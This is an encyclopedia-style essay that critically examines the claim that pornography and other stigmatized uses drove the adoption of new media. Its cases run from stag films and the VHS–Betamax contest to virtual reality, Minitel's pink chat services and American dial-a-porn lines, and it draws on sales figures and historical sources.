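# Stigmatized and adult uses as early drivers of new communication technologies

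## The claim that stigmatized uses drive new media

Journalists, market analysts and some historians of technology hold that pornography and other disreputable uses help new communication media to succeed. They usually point out that sexual material appeared early on a series of inventions, from the printing press and the photograph to videotape and the web. Gaudiosi (2015), in *Why porn is virtual reality's dirty little secret*, quotes a typical version of the claim from Gene Munster, an analyst at the investment bank Piper Jaffray, who said "History repeats itself" and credited adult entertainment with driving sales of VHS, DVD, Blu-ray, high definition, mobile and online video. Adult content means sexually explicit material made for and used by adults, and it counts as pornography when someone sells or shares it to arouse. Stigmatized uses also include anything else people do with a technology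 that they would rather not mention to neighbours or employers.

Home movies are a small, early example. In the 1950s, 8mm film equipment, which was cheaper and easier to use than the older 16mm equipment, became popular with amateurs, and camera stores quietly began renting out short pornographic films known as stag films. *When Sex Drives Technological Innovation*, an article in *American Heritage*, quotes a government report on obscenity as finding that these films "served as a catalyst for the rental or purchase of movie projectors" and other equipment. According to the article, this was the first time pornography was "demonstrably" helping to sell a new technology.

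This claim is stronger than the evidence for it. The magazine gives no count of the projectors that people bought to watch stag films. *Gauging a Revolution*, by the film historian Schaefer (2002), reports that companies had been selling nude "art studies" on 16mm to home collectors, by mail and through camera stores, since at least the mid-1930s. Other firms sold the same households newsreels, sports films and comedies, and families also bought cameras to film themselves. Many of them would probably have moved to 8mm for the price alone. Some people did buy or rent equipment partly to watch sex films, and somebody in the trade noticed, but the number of such customers is unknown.

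### Five claims in one

The popular claim bundles together five statements, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Adult users buy first. People who want sexual material make up a large share of a technology's earliest customers. Sales records or surveys from the first years would show this.
2. Adult uses supply the first profits. Here the evidence has to come from accounts, since a popular use can still lose money.
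3. Adult businesses invent methods that others copy, such as ways to take payment or send video. A historian would have to establish who did it first, and also that the later firms learned it from them.
4. Adult businesses decide which of two competing standards wins, as in the story that pornography chose VHS over Betamax. For this to hold, adult material must have been easier to get on one standard, and the difference must have moved enough buyers to matter.
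5. The adult share falls as the mainstream arrives. Only a series of measurements over several years can show a decline.

People who argue for the whole claim often prove only one of its five parts. A photograph dealer's drawer of nudes from the 1850s is evidence that sexual use came early, but not that photography would have failed without such pictures. One part can also be true without the others. A medium might draw many adult users who pay nothing, or an adult firm might invent a useful payment system for a medium that would have succeeded anyway.

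### Early adopters, critical mass and stigma

Much of the vocabulary for studying new technologies comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). Rogers plotted the people who eventually adopt an innovation on a bell curve and grouped them by when they adopt it. The first 2.5% are innovators and the next 13.5% are early adopters, followed by two large majorities and a final 16% of laggards. In looser use, an early adopter is anyone who buys or uses a technology while it is still expensive, awkward and rare, which covers both of the first two groups. If ten million people will eventually own a device, those two groups total 1.6 million. That is enough to keep a manufacturer in business for a while, and these people may want quite different things from later adopters.

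Critical mass, which Rogers took up in later work, is the number of users beyond which a technology keeps spreading without special inducement. Each new subscriber to a telephone or messaging service directly benefits the next, who has one more person to reach. With video players the effect is indirect, because more machines in homes make it worthwhile to release more tapes, and a wider choice of tapes leads more people to buy machines. Below the threshold, many people wait for others to join first. A technology in this position needs customers who have a reason to buy it even when few others do.

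Adult users are plausible early adopters of a new medium. Someone who wants to watch a sex film at home needs a machine and a film, and does not much care whether the neighbours own a machine too. *The Irresistible Rise of Porn* (Bakker and Taalas, 2007) assumes that demand for sexual material is large and persistent, while the difficulty of getting it changes over time. Laws, embarrassment and distance all limit access. A new medium that removes one of these obstacles meets an existing demand and has few respectable rivals. The most obvious gain is privacy, since the viewer no longer has to walk into a cinema or a shop.

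Customers for stigmatized uses have also paid high prices. In the late 1960s, small storefront cinemas in San Francisco began showing 16mm sex films. Schaefer puts their tickets at $3 to $5, when mainstream cinemas charged $2 on average. American Heritage cites the historian David Morton's finding that prostitutes were the main home users of answering machines in the 1950s, when the best model cost $800.

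Sellers' circumstances also affected who adopted 16mm film. Established sex cinemas in the 1960s had 35mm projectors and a steady clientele, so they had little reason to install 16mm equipment that threw a dimmer picture. Film students and other low-end operators had a reason to use it, because a Dallas distributor estimated that about $3,000 would open a 16mm house, and people who already worked on the edge of the law had little reputation to lose. Profits were often small, since an average San Francisco storefront cost roughly $3,500 a week to run in 1970 and researchers at the time estimated that most took in about $4,000. The technology also influenced the content. Schaefer's main argument is that cheap 16mm film helped bring about the feature-length hardcore movie.

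Demand from adult customers does not bring a technology to critical mass by itself. Their purchases also have to make the technology cheaper or more useful for later buyers, for instance by creating enough demand for machines to lower the price, or by keeping shops open until other films arrive. If no one else buys it, the technology remains a specialist product.

### Coopersmith's pattern and Johnson's defence

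Jonathan Coopersmith, a historian of technology at Texas A&M University, turned the popular claim into a general account of how media spread. *Pornography, videotape and the Internet* (Coopersmith, 2000) covers video recorders, camcorders, computers, the internet and Minitel, the French network of home terminals. In his account, pornography stirred interest in each technology while it was still expensive, because the technology offered more privacy and easier access to pornography than older ways of getting it. Pornography's customers gave equipment makers a market and became familiar with the technology. As prices fell and other uses grew, pornography became less important, he writes, "relatively, but not absolutely".

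Pornography's share of a new medium's sales is easily confused with its total sales. Suppose it accounts for 50 of the first 100 tapes sold in a town and, ten years later, for 200 out of 2,000. Its sales have quadrupled while its share has fallen from a half to a tenth, so the trade is growing even though the medium no longer depends on it.

Coopersmith also describes how camcorders and home computers let ordinary people produce and distribute pornography, which blurred the line between customer and producer. *Does Your Mother Know What You Really Do?*, a 2006 article in *History and Technology*, continues the account with computer-based pornography.

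This thesis is narrower than Munster's because it limits pornography's role to the early diffusion of certain technologies and predicts that the role will shrink. Coopersmith's explanation also applies to uses other than pornography. Coopersmith told American Heritage that people use every technology for what they want, and that sex is one of the first things they want and religion is another. If both appear early on nearly every medium, their early appearance doesn't show which of them drove its adoption.

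Peter Johnson had already drawn a legal conclusion from much the same history. *Pornography Drives Technology* (Johnson, 1996), published in a communications law journal while Americans were arguing over internet censorship, listed the media that pornographers had advanced, from vernacular speech and movable type to cable television, 900-number phone lines and the internet. Johnson argued that pornography is a positive good because it encourages people to experiment with new technology, and not merely an evil that the First Amendment obliges Americans to tolerate. He concluded that society should see online pornographers as "explorers who pave the roads for civilization to follow" and leave them alone.

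Bakker and Taalas credit Johnson with covering most media of recent centuries, but object that the analysis lacks empirical data for most of them. The older examples also stretch the definition of pornography. Their account begins with Boccaccio's *Decameron* and Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*, whose bawdy stories supposedly helped spread written Italian and English, but few readers today would call either book pornography.

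Even if pornography did speed up the adoption of video recorders, a legislator would still have to weigh that benefit against whatever harm the material does, and ask whether the new medium still depends on pornography. On Coopersmith's account, that dependence declines every year. Johnson's defence, unlike one based on free speech alone, is therefore strongest when a medium is new and weakens as it matures.

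### Why the evidence is weak

People who sell pornography have often had good reason to keep no records, or to keep them private. Schaefer calls the history of filmed pornography "fragmentary, frequently unreliable", and made of folklore as much as fact. Official inquiries had the same problem. In 1967 the US Congress authorized a Commission on Obscenity and Pornography to investigate the traffic in sexual goods. Muchmore points out in *I object to the term smut* that the commission needed the industry's cooperation to do this. Its picture of the market therefore depended in part on the people it was investigating.

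Estimates of the adult industry's size vary widely. Bakker and Taalas cite figures of $30 million to $270 million for the European industry around 1970, and $175 million to $1 billion for the American online market in 2000. They write that the earlier figures rest on "very uncertain and perhaps even dubious sources" and that the later ones are often educated guesswork. Any claim about what share of a medium's early revenue came from pornography is therefore just as uncertain.

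Many of those who publish figures on the adult market benefit from large ones. An adult company looking for investors wants its market to appear huge, and a research firm sells more reports about a market that seems about to grow quickly. Once a newspaper has printed such a figure, later writers can cite the newspaper. Even Bakker and Taalas, who remark that reliable documentation for the VHS story is hard to find, retell it from a string of secondary sources.

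The evidence for the claim also suffers from selection bias. The Independent's *An age-old trade at the cutting edge* says that pornographers have "unerringly picked winning media", and cites printing, photography and VHS as proof. Those are all winners because the writer chose them from among the media that everyone still remembers. A fair test would compare the success rate of technologies with early adult use to that of technologies without it, which requires counting both successes and failures in each group. The familiar list includes only successes with early adult use.

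Computing, one of the most important technologies of the century, reached offices and homes with almost no help from pornography. The Internet History Podcast repeats the warning that developers who ignore the pornography audience may suffer the fate of Betamax, but it also says that pornography "basically played no role in the development of computing". For decades computers handled only text, and there was hardly any way to distribute or view pornography on them until shortly before the web. Even a complete set of cases would not settle whether pornography helps a medium succeed, because pornographers who want customers have every reason to move to a medium that already looks likely to win.

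### Virtual reality

Virtual reality (VR) had early adult use but no mass market. A VR headset covers the eyes and shows a scene that shifts as the wearer's head turns, which made it an obvious prospect for pornography. By July 2015, before the main consumer headsets had gone on sale, dozens of websites sold VR pornography, according to an analyst quoted by Gaudiosi. Travis Jakel of Piper Jaffray forecast that it would be a $1 billion business by 2020.

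Jakel's figures for 2016 are more modest than the headline number, and they can be partly checked. Jakel expected 3% of VR users to spend an average of $35 each on adult content, or $13 million in total, compared with $35 million for games and $15 million for films. Pornography ranked third even in this enthusiastic forecast, with about a fifth of the combined spending. The forecast also implies roughly 12 million VR users. The industry shipped 6.3 million devices that year, according to figures from the research firm SuperData reported in Fortune (2017), and most of the buyers were gamers. Roberts (2017) wrote in the same article that pornography might still drive sales, but a SuperData analyst said that early users had found the virtual partners "strange and almost grotesque" and that there was still not much to watch.

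There was demand for adult VR. The adult platform SexLikeReal had more than 1.5 million monthly users in 2020 by its own count, though this figure does not show how many of them bought a headset to watch adult content. Producers are also still making adult VR. AVN's *Geishakyd Makes Sex Like Real Debut* (2026), a notice in the adult trade press, announced a new VR title in July 2026.

Headset shipments are falling. Shipments of Meta's Quest, the leading line, fell 42.3% in 2025, which Ubrani and Llamas (2026) of the market research firm IDC attribute to supply problems and weakening demand outside core gamers. Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026) reports that VR headset shipments fell 18% year on year in the second quarter of 2026, with business demand holding up better than consumer demand. The research firm Omdia, cited in Telecompaper's *Global XR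 headwear shipments fall 39% in H1 on headset slump*, counted 1.9 million headsets and display glasses in the first half of 2026, down 39% from a year earlier. Glasses made up a quarter of that total, up from a tenth, so headset shipments alone must have fallen by about half.

IDC's *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools* shows a small rise for the whole category in the second quarter, all from glasses. IDC counts the Quest as a "mixed reality" headset because it can also show the wearer's surroundings. IDC expects mixed reality headsets to decline in 2026 and recover later, and pure VR devices to fade from the market. These firms all sell market research and use different categories, but they agree on the direction for headsets.

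VR use is also low. About a third of Germans have tried a headset, and only 12% use one at least weekly, mostly for games, according to the industry association Bitkom's survey *VR-Brillen* (2026).

The founder of the headset maker Oculus had promised an open platform, and buyers could get VR pornography outside the company's store. This weakens the defense that VR pornography never had a fair chance because Facebook, which owned Oculus, was not expected to allow it in the store. Analysts' explanations for falling headset sales have little to do with content. In ICT Business' *XR Headwear Shipments Fell 39 Percent in 1H26*, Omdia's George Jijiashvili says that newer Quests with better specifications failed to widen the audience much, and a colleague says that consumers will now give up some immersion for a lighter device. Price is another obstacle, and Meta raised its prices in April 2026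 to cover the cost of memory chips. The company now says it will ship new VR devices only when it has "major breakthroughs". Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026) lists the next one, a pair of VR glasses due in spring 2027, at $1,299.99.

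## Home video recorders and the VHS-Betamax question

Like virtual reality, the videocassette recorder (VCR) had early adult uses, but it also reached a mass market. Sony released the Betamax in Japan in 1975 for about $800. The Victor Company of Japan (JVC) followed in 1976 with VHS, whose cassettes did not work in Sony's machines. *Videos & Privacy* (Brown, 1987) reports that more than half of American households owned a VCR by 1987. Two popular claims are that adult tapes persuaded people to buy recorders and that they made VHS win. The first could be true without the second, because adult tapes could have sold both kinds of recorder equally well.

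### Adult tapes in the early market

American Heritage, citing Coopersmith, reports that sexually explicit (X-rated) tapes reached American shops in 1977, a year before regular Hollywood releases. X-rated films accounted for over half of recorded-tape sales for several years, but less than a quarter by the mid-1980s. *Report on Home Video* (Lennon, 1980), a digest of trade news for the Canadian government, supports the early figure, citing a 1979 Gallup finding that X-rated films made up 60% of recorded-tape sales.

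Adult films on cassette soon had competition from Hollywood. Andre Blay's distribution company, Magnetic Video, was the first to offer feature films on cassette, after he obtained part of the Fox studio's catalogue. *The Death and Life of the Back Room* (Alilunas, 2010) dates this deal to 1978, but the reference publisher EBSCO traces Blay's business and the whole recorded-video trade to 1977. Adult films therefore had a head start of a year at most.

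Adult films' share of tape sales varied greatly from shop to shop and was already falling by 1980. In Lennon's digest, the seller That's Entertainment said adult films had gone from 85–90% of its tape sales to 75%, and Sounds Unlimited reported a fall from 50% to 35%. Video Shack, which Alilunas describes as the first retail video store in the United States, had started in 1978 in the lobby of an adult cinema in Manhattan. Even there, X-rated tapes made up only about 40% of sales, and the company expected a further drop. A fourth seller attributed the decline to competition from new titles, fading novelty and the poor quality of adult films.

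Shops probably depended on adult tapes more than anyone else in the business. Alilunas cites early estimates that adult films made up as much as half of all rentals before Hollywood began releasing films steadily on tape, and nearly 15% of the average store's profits afterwards. The historian Frederick Wasser wrote in *Veni, Vidi, Video* that X-rated material "created the infrastructure for video distribution". Alilunas quotes him but complains that he offers little detail to support the claim. Alilunas later wrote a history of the adult industry's move from film to tape, *Smutty Little Movies* (2016).

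Patchen Barss, who wrote *The Erotic Engine*, extends the argument to manufacturers. In a passage quoted in Digital Trends' *Does porn still have the power to push new tech*, he says that less than 1% of American households had a VCR in 1979, and that pornography's customers spent enough on machines and tapes to keep the market viable for both manufacturers and rental stores. The claim is less plausible for manufacturers than for rental stores. Japanese factories made about 2.2 million home recorders that year, and American dealers took only about 500,000. Most of the others were sold outside the United States, many of them in Japan, where people used them almost entirely to record television.

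### Why people bought recorders

American owners also said they wanted to record television. In autumn 1978 the ratings company Arbitron asked 300 of them why they had bought a machine. Lennon reports that 53% wanted to record programmes while they were at work or asleep, 20% to record one programme while watching another, and 16% to record films. The list of reasons does not include playing bought or rented tapes. Arbitron warned that its sample was not random, and some owners may have been unwilling to tell a television ratings company that they had bought an expensive machine to watch pornography. But Gallup, whose research produced the 60% figure, also concluded that recorded tapes were not yet a good enough reason to buy a recorder.

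People were buying recorders before there was much to play on them. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992), a business history of the two formats, lists annual production figures that add up to about 305,000 machines by the end of 1976, when explicit tapes had not yet reached American shops.

Cable television gave people another reason to buy a video recorder. According to a cable trade journal that Lennon cites, recorder sales in Oklahoma City quadrupled within days of cable's arrival. Subscribers could copy films from the premium channels, and people without cable could get a copy the day after a film's first showing for $20 plus the price of a blank cassette. The journal had an interest in cable's success, but the police and the film studios were also finding large numbers of illegal tapes. In one set of raids, investigators recovered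 copies of *Star Wars*, *Jaws* and dozens of other films.

Figures for tape sales leave out this illegal trade, so they understate the demand for ordinary films. They may also understate the demand for pornography. An Ottawa dealer told Lennon that X-rated films were very popular and that shops usually sold them under the counter. At least one American forecast of the recorded-tape market excluded such films.

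### What the sales figures allow

Waterman's *Prerecorded Home Video and the Distribution of Theatrical Feature Films* gives American wholesale figures that can be used to estimate the number of adult tapes. It puts adult films at 14% of recorded-cassette volume in 1983. The best available share for 1979 is Gallup's 60%.

| United States | 1979 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorders sold to dealers | 0.5 million | 4.1 million |
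| Blank cassettes | 10 million | 57 million |
| Recorded cassettes | 2.6 million | 9.5 million |
| Adult share of recorded cassettes | 60% | 14% |
| Adult cassettes (estimate) | 1.6 million | 1.3 million |
| Adult share of all cassettes, blank and recorded (estimate) | 12% | 2% |

Americans owned about 1.1 million recorders at the start of 1980, so the 1979 estimate works out to about one and a half adult tapes per machine, compared with nine blank ones. If Waterman's 2.6 million recorded cassettes left out adult films entirely, Gallup's share would imply another 3.9 million adult tapes, or between three and four per machine. Even then, blank tapes would have outnumbered adult ones by more than two to one. Owners could copy a borrowed sex film onto a blank tape, but the surveys suggest that they mostly recorded television.

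The 1983 estimate is less certain because Waterman does not say whether the 14% refers to cassettes or to dollars. If it refers to dollars, about $56 million of the $400 million that dealers spent on recorded cassettes went to adult films, and the number of adult tapes depends on how their prices compared with those of other films.

Adult films could make up most of the recorded tapes sold even though most owners of video recorders never bought one, because a small group of keen customers can dominate a market of this size. Cusumano and colleagues report that three-quarters of American owners in the late 1970s bought no recorded tapes. If the remaining quarter, about 275,000 households, had bought all 2.6 million cassettes sold in 1979, they would have averaged nine or ten each. The actual average was lower because rental shops bought some of the tapes.

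The same figures limit the share of owners who could have bought a recorder for adult tapes. If only a quarter of owners bought recorded tapes, at most a quarter could have bought a recorder to play adult films they planned to own, and some of that quarter surely wanted other films. A survey that the trade discussed in the spring of 1980 found that half of all owners had bought a recorded tape at some point, which would raise the limit. Counting renters would raise it too. Fotomat, a chain that rented out films, said in 1979 that rentals in the western states outnumbered sales by three to one.

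By 1983, sales to dealers were a poor guide to what people watched. Waterman says that rentals usually made up 80% to 99% of a video store's transactions. A film cost $1 to $5 to rent and $25 to $80 to buy. In a 1982 survey by the ratings company Nielsen, recorder owners watched an average of 1.8 recorded tapes in four weeks, or about 23 a year. With roughly 7.4 million recorders in use on average during 1983, that rate implies about 170 million viewings, or 18 for every new cassette.

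If adult films had the same share of viewings as they had of wholesale volume, Americans watched them about 24 million times that year. Alilunas reports that adult rentals had passed 100 million a year by 1987. The audience for adult films was therefore growing even though their share of the market had fallen sharply, as Coopersmith's general pattern predicts. The audience was also changing. Brown surveyed customers of neighbourhood rental shops and found that women watched X-rated tapes too, apparently often with a partner.

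Many owners still had little interest in prerecorded tapes of any kind. Cusumano and colleagues cite a finding that 40% of American owners in 1983 never used them, and that only 8% called them important. Adult tapes probably persuaded some early customers to buy a recorder, but they can't account for the boom that followed. Dealers bought twice as many recorders in 1983 as in 1982, and by then prices had been falling for some time and most of the tapes on the shelves were Hollywood films.

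### Video cameras

A similar claim about home video cameras has less evidence behind it. American Heritage quotes a business reporter who wrote in 1978 that it was "an open secret" that sex was the biggest market, and that manufacturers were fooling themselves if they expected the product to help people watch more cultural and sports events. The reporter may not have been writing about cameras, though. The magazine added the words "the cameras" in brackets, and a machine that helps people watch more sports sounds more like a recorder.

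Few people owned a video camera. A 1978 Japanese industry survey, based on 187 questionnaires, found that 4% of recorder owners had one, while nearly 99% used their recorders to tape broadcasts. Early cameras had to be connected to a separate recorder. Sony sold the first camcorder, which combined the two, in July 1983. Some couples filmed themselves, but American Heritage gives no sales figures showing how many cameras were bought for that purpose.

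### How VHS overtook Betamax

Cusumano and colleagues place the decisive moves in the format war between mid-1974 and 1977, when hardly any recorded tapes existed for the home. In September 1974, Sony showed RCA, one of the two leading American television brands, the Betamax, which could record for only one hour. RCA had just tested 200 of its own recorders with customers and concluded that a successful machine needed to record for at least two hours. Matsushita, the much larger manufacturer that controlled JVC, raised the same objection. JVC was already designing VHS to record for two hours.

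Sony was also a difficult partner. It had begun preparing its factories before it asked other companies to adopt the Betamax, so any change to the design would have been expensive. When Hitachi asked for a licence in July 1975, Sony refused because it was still improving the machine and hoped to win over Matsushita. It was also unwilling to build recorders for other companies to sell under their own names. JVC willingly supplied such machines to Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi, and invited its partners to help improve the format.

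Sony and JVC both recruited other companies to their video formats, but JVC recruited more. Sony at first resisted sharing Betamax, but Toshiba, Sanyo and the American company Zenith adopted it in early 1977. By 1983–84, 40 brands sold VHS machines and 12 sold Betamax. Popular accounts often oversimplify this history by describing Betamax as closed and VHS as open. Smithsonian Magazine's *This Revolutionary but Largely Forgotten Video Recorder Debuted 50 Years Ago* quotes an expert who says that Sony wanted to keep the technology in-house, and the analyst Steve Duplessie, quoted by Computerwoche, calls Betamax proprietary.

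RCA's decision had the greatest effect in the United States. In February 1977 it asked Matsushita for a recorder that "could record a football game", which meant at least three hours. Matsushita put 70 engineers on the problem and doubled the recording time to four hours in two months, mainly by slowing the tape and narrowing its tracks. JVC's staff objected that this would spoil the picture. By the end of March, Matsushita had agreed to supply RCA with about 50,000 machines that year. General Electric, Magnavox and other American brands then chose VHS because they expected the format RCA supported to win.

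Matsushita could also make more recorders than its rivals. In 1978 it had the capacity to build 100,000 a month, while the three main Betamax manufacturers together could build 65,000. Its greater capacity helped RCA undercut Sony in August 1977. Zenith, which was paying Sony $100 more for each Betamax than RCA paid Matsushita for a VHS machine, demanded new terms. Sony and Zenith took more than two months to match RCA's prices.

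Production figures from Cusumano and colleagues show how quickly the lead changed hands.

| Year | Betamax share of the two formats | VHS share | Longest Betamax recording at year's end | Longest VHS recording at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 100% | – | 1 hour | – |
| 1976 | 61% | 39% | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| 1977 | 56% | 44% | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| 1978 | 40% | 60% | 3 hours | 4 hours |
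| 1979 | 39% | 61% | 4.5 hours | 6 hours |

Recording time alone does not explain these figures. Digital Trends blames Betamax's defeat on a "single technological limitation", its one-hour tapes, but Sony had a two-hour machine by March 1977, before VHS took the lead. Cusumano and colleagues find that neither format kept an advantage in features, prices or picture quality for long. Hall (2026), in *Adult movies were not the reason Betamax really lost the video wars*, puts the original Betamax picture at about 250 lines of horizontal detail and VHS at 240, and says that Sony gave up this small advantage when it doubled its recording time. Cusumano and colleagues attribute the VHS lead to JVC's alliances and Matsushita's investment in production.

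### Adult films on both formats

Adult films came out on both VHS and Betamax, although people who credit pornography with the VHS victory usually say that Sony banned them from Betamax. An adult-industry speaker quoted by Computerwoche said the business was "putting movies on both VHS and Beta", and Barss found no shortage of X-rated material on Sony's format. Hall points out that Sony made machines and blank tapes and had no power over what other companies recorded on them.

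The story may have grown out of a real policy. Film companies usually paid a duplication plant to copy their tapes in bulk, and Sony said it would not allow adult films to be made on its equipment. Hall suspects the policy applied only to Sony's own duplication service. Adult companies could use independent plants, which were willing to copy their films onto Betamax.

The timing is also a problem for the story. VHS took the lead in 1978, only a year after explicit tapes reached American shops and while most American owners were buying no recorded tapes. Factories made about 878,000 VHS recorders that year and 594,000 Betamax machines. Adult films alone would have had to move about 140,000 buyers from Betamax to VHS to produce this gap. VHS was also ahead outside the United States. According to Lennon's report, it had 50% of the Japanese market in 1978 to Betamax's 40%, and 38% of the western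 European market to Betamax's 9%. In Europe, JVC had signed up most of the brands that did not use a third format from the Dutch company Philips.

Recorded tapes affected the contest later. RCA gave away two Magnetic Video cassettes with each recorder in 1978, and Magnetic Video expanded until it could copy 2.4 VHS tapes for every Betamax tape. By 1980, according to one estimate, VHS brought in 70% to 90% of American cassette dealers' revenue. As renting became popular, demand for VHS tapes and demand for VHS machines increased each other, which widened the VHS lead.

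Adult films were part of that stock, but Hollywood and other cinema features made up 67% of recorded-cassette volume in 1983, nearly five times the adult share. Betamax production grew until 1984, when factories made about 6 million machines, but VHS was by then outselling Betamax four to one. Zenith switched to VHS that year, and Betamax production collapsed. Cusumano and colleagues think VHS would probably have won eventually even without the rental boom, which mainly ensured that Betamax did not survive as a second format.

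### Blu-ray and HD DVD

In 2006, the Betamax story was used to predict which of two incompatible high-definition discs, Blu-ray or HD DVD, would replace the DVD. Ron Wagner of the television company E! Entertainment told *Macworld* that the adult industry's support for VHS had killed Betamax. Hall reports that Wagner said E! was backing Blu-ray for the same reason.

In January 2007, Slashdot's *Adult Film Industry Moving To HD DVD* reported that several adult companies had chosen HD DVD over Blu-ray, mainly because it was cheaper to manufacture. The item repeated the VHS story as evidence that their choice might matter. It also cited a German report that American Blu-ray pressing plants were turning adult companies away. These reported refusals were closer to the supposed ban on Betamax pornography than anything Sony had done in the 1970s. According to Digital Trends, many people predicted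 that HD DVD would win because adult producers preferred it.

Blu-ray won after Sony built the kind of alliance it had failed to build for Betamax. Its partners' products made a Blu-ray player worth owning, and as the number of players grew, other companies had a reason to support the format.

This result is weak evidence about 1978, when a cassette was one of the few ways to watch a sex film at home. By 2007 anyone with a fast internet connection had plenty of others, and Digital Trends argues that such easy access had weakened pornography's influence on new formats. But the adult companies' preferred disc lost, which counts against the rule that forecasters had drawn from the Betamax story. Duplessie had doubted the rule from the start and expected the adult industry to supply "what the consumer wants", like any other business.

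## Minitel and pay-per-minute telephone lines

Minitel was a French network of text terminals that the state gave away. Its users therefore didn't need to buy expensive equipment, unlike people in the late 1970s who needed a video recorder to watch sex films on tape at home. Each terminal had a small screen and a keyboard and connected to text services over an ordinary telephone line. People used the terminals to look up phone numbers, check their bank accounts, play games and chat with strangers. According to *Minitel* (Mailland and Driscoll, 2017), they were doing this a decade before the internet became mainstream.

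According to the OECD's *France's Experience with the Minitel* (1998), the DGT, the state telephone administration that later became France Télécom, opened the network to the public in 1983 and had given out 5 million terminals by 1991. The government wanted extra telephone revenue, and Technics History's *The Era of Fragmentation, Part 3* (2020) describes the project as an attempt to stimulate the whole French technology sector as well.

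Adult tapes may have led some people to buy video recorders, but Minitel terminals were free, so sexual services could not have increased hardware sales. They could only bring in traffic and money once people had a terminal.

### Billing by the minute

A Minitel user dialled a number such as 3615, typed a service's short code, often copied from a billboard or magazine advertisement, and paid by the minute while connected. The DGT collected the charge through the telephone bill and passed a share to the company that ran the service. Fox (2022) describes this system, known as the *kiosque*, in *Minitel*, a summary of Mailland and Driscoll's book on the network. Telephone or data services that charge through the phone bill and split the money between carrier and provider are called premium-rate services. The OECD lists rates of about 50 to 75 francs an hour for 3615.

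The bill gave the customer's total minutes but not the times of the calls or the names of the services. According to an account quoted in Greenspun's *Computers and Sex in the 1980s (Minitel)* (2018), the DGT left out these details because regional newspapers had attacked the network as a Big Brother project, and it needed to reassure the public that it was not watching what people did.

The same arrangement suited erotic chat services, known in French as *messageries roses* (pink message services). Customers needed no credit card or subscription, and a spouse who opened the phone bill could see the total but not which services they had used. Customers wrote much of the text for one another, so operators had little to produce, and an information service could cost as little as 100,000 francs to start. Longer conversations earned more for both the operator and the DGT. Some services employed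 staff who pretended to be receptive women, and Bakker and Taalas report that 5,000 people soon worked in the pink services.

Many customers were apparently calling from work, at their employers' expense. Monthly calls to 3615 services fell from 70.6 million in January 1987 to 52 million in November, and the OECD attributes part of the drop to companies that barred such calls from office terminals. These bans covered the banks, games and travel agencies that used 3615 as well as chat.

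### How much of the traffic was sexual

American Heritage, drawing on Coopersmith, reports that between a third and a half of all Minitel traffic was sexual in the early years. The OECD's figures for chat services, which it calls "personals", fit this range best as a share of consumer traffic, excluding business services and the electronic telephone directory.

| Personals on Minitel | 1987 | 1988 | 1992 |
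|---|---|---|---|
| Share of consumer time online | almost 50% | 34.6% | 26.9% |
| Share of all time online | – | 19% | 15.2% |
| Hours per year | 24 million | 14 million (estimate) | 17 million (estimate) |

The estimates are based on the hours people spent on the directory, which the OECD reports both as a total and as a share of traffic.

Personals' share of Minitel use fell as the number of services grew from 7,196 in October 1987 to 23,227 in October 1993, according to the OECD. Time spent on personals still seems to have grown by about a fifth between 1988 and 1992, which fits Coopersmith's pattern.

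The steep fall between 1987 and 1988 is harder to believe. If personals lost 10 million hours in a year, other consumer services must have gained about 14 million, because total time on the two main consumer numbers rose. More likely, the 1987 figure covers a wider range of chat services than the 1988 figure. The figures for all years also include time spent by people looking for company or a date, so they are better read as an upper limit on sexual use.

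Time online also overstates how many people used chat services, because a directory search took a minute or two while a chat could last all evening. In a 1988 survey by the French statistics office, 85% of Minitel users had consulted the directory during the previous month. The OECD nevertheless attributes the network's growth from 1983 to 1987 primarily to personals. This is plausible for paid traffic, but the free terminals and the directory did more to put Minitel in people's homes.

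### The French state as regulator and beneficiary

The DGT earned money from every minute of erotic chat. If all 24 million hours in 1987 were on 3615 and billed at the lowest rate the OECD lists, customers paid about 1.2 billion francs, which the DGT and the operators shared. The state may also have profited as an investor. In the written parliamentary question *Minitel*, Christine Boutin asked the government which companies at least 30% owned by the DGT hosted pink services on their computers, and how much money those services made.

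The government and the DGT were fairly tolerant of the services until 1987, when opposition members of parliament and the press made them a question of public morals. Gérard Longuet, the telecommunications minister, said it was immoral to spend billions in public funds "so that a few bulletin-board services can enrich themselves shamelessly", but he did not propose closing them. The government and France Télécom adopted a code of conduct, set different rates for different classes of service and began advertising Minitel to businesses. A decree of October 1987 created an advisory committee for the *kiosque*.

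Criminal law gave the state little control at first. In another parliamentary question, titled *Minitel*, Alain Jonemann quotes a Paris court's July 1988 finding that no existing law allowed it to punish the director of a Minitel service. The state had more control through its contracts with the operators, which it renegotiated that year. A later question in the Assemblée nationale's records shows that a company also had to register with the CPPAP, the commission that grants publications press status, to enter the chat market.

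Histel France's *Les sages du Minitel* (2025), which reproduces an article from January 1990, credits France Télécom and two advisory bodies with clarifying service providers' responsibilities. It says Minitel had by then lost its image as an unruly child. However, personals were still the leading consumer service apart from the directory in 1992, and members of parliament kept complaining. Serge Charles, in a question titled *Minitel*, objected that free newspapers were delivering advertisements for pink services to homes with children.

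### American telephone sex lines

In the United States, telephone sex grew out of recorded messages. American Heritage dates the business to 1982, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that the telephone company could no longer have a monopoly on such messages. Some of its new competitors offered recorded descriptions of sex, which the press and the courts called "dial-a-porn".

In *Carlin Communications Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* (1984), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, gave figures for the early trade in telephone sex lines. Drake Publisher started a line in the New York area in February 1983, and Carlin Communications took it over a month later. By May it was receiving 800,000 calls a day, compared with 79,000 for horse-race results, the next most popular recorded service.

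Callers paid no more than the ordinary telephone rate. Carlin received two cents a call, and the telephone companies kept the rest. For the 180 million calls made in the year to February 1984, Carlin's share would have been about $3.6 million. Carlin advertised the numbers in adult magazines, some of them owned by Drake. In Los Angeles, Carlin's affiliate Sable Communications shared its revenue with the telephone company Pacific Bell. Sable earned nothing from callers in other states (Rubens 1990, *First Amendment--Disconnecting Dial-A-Porn*).

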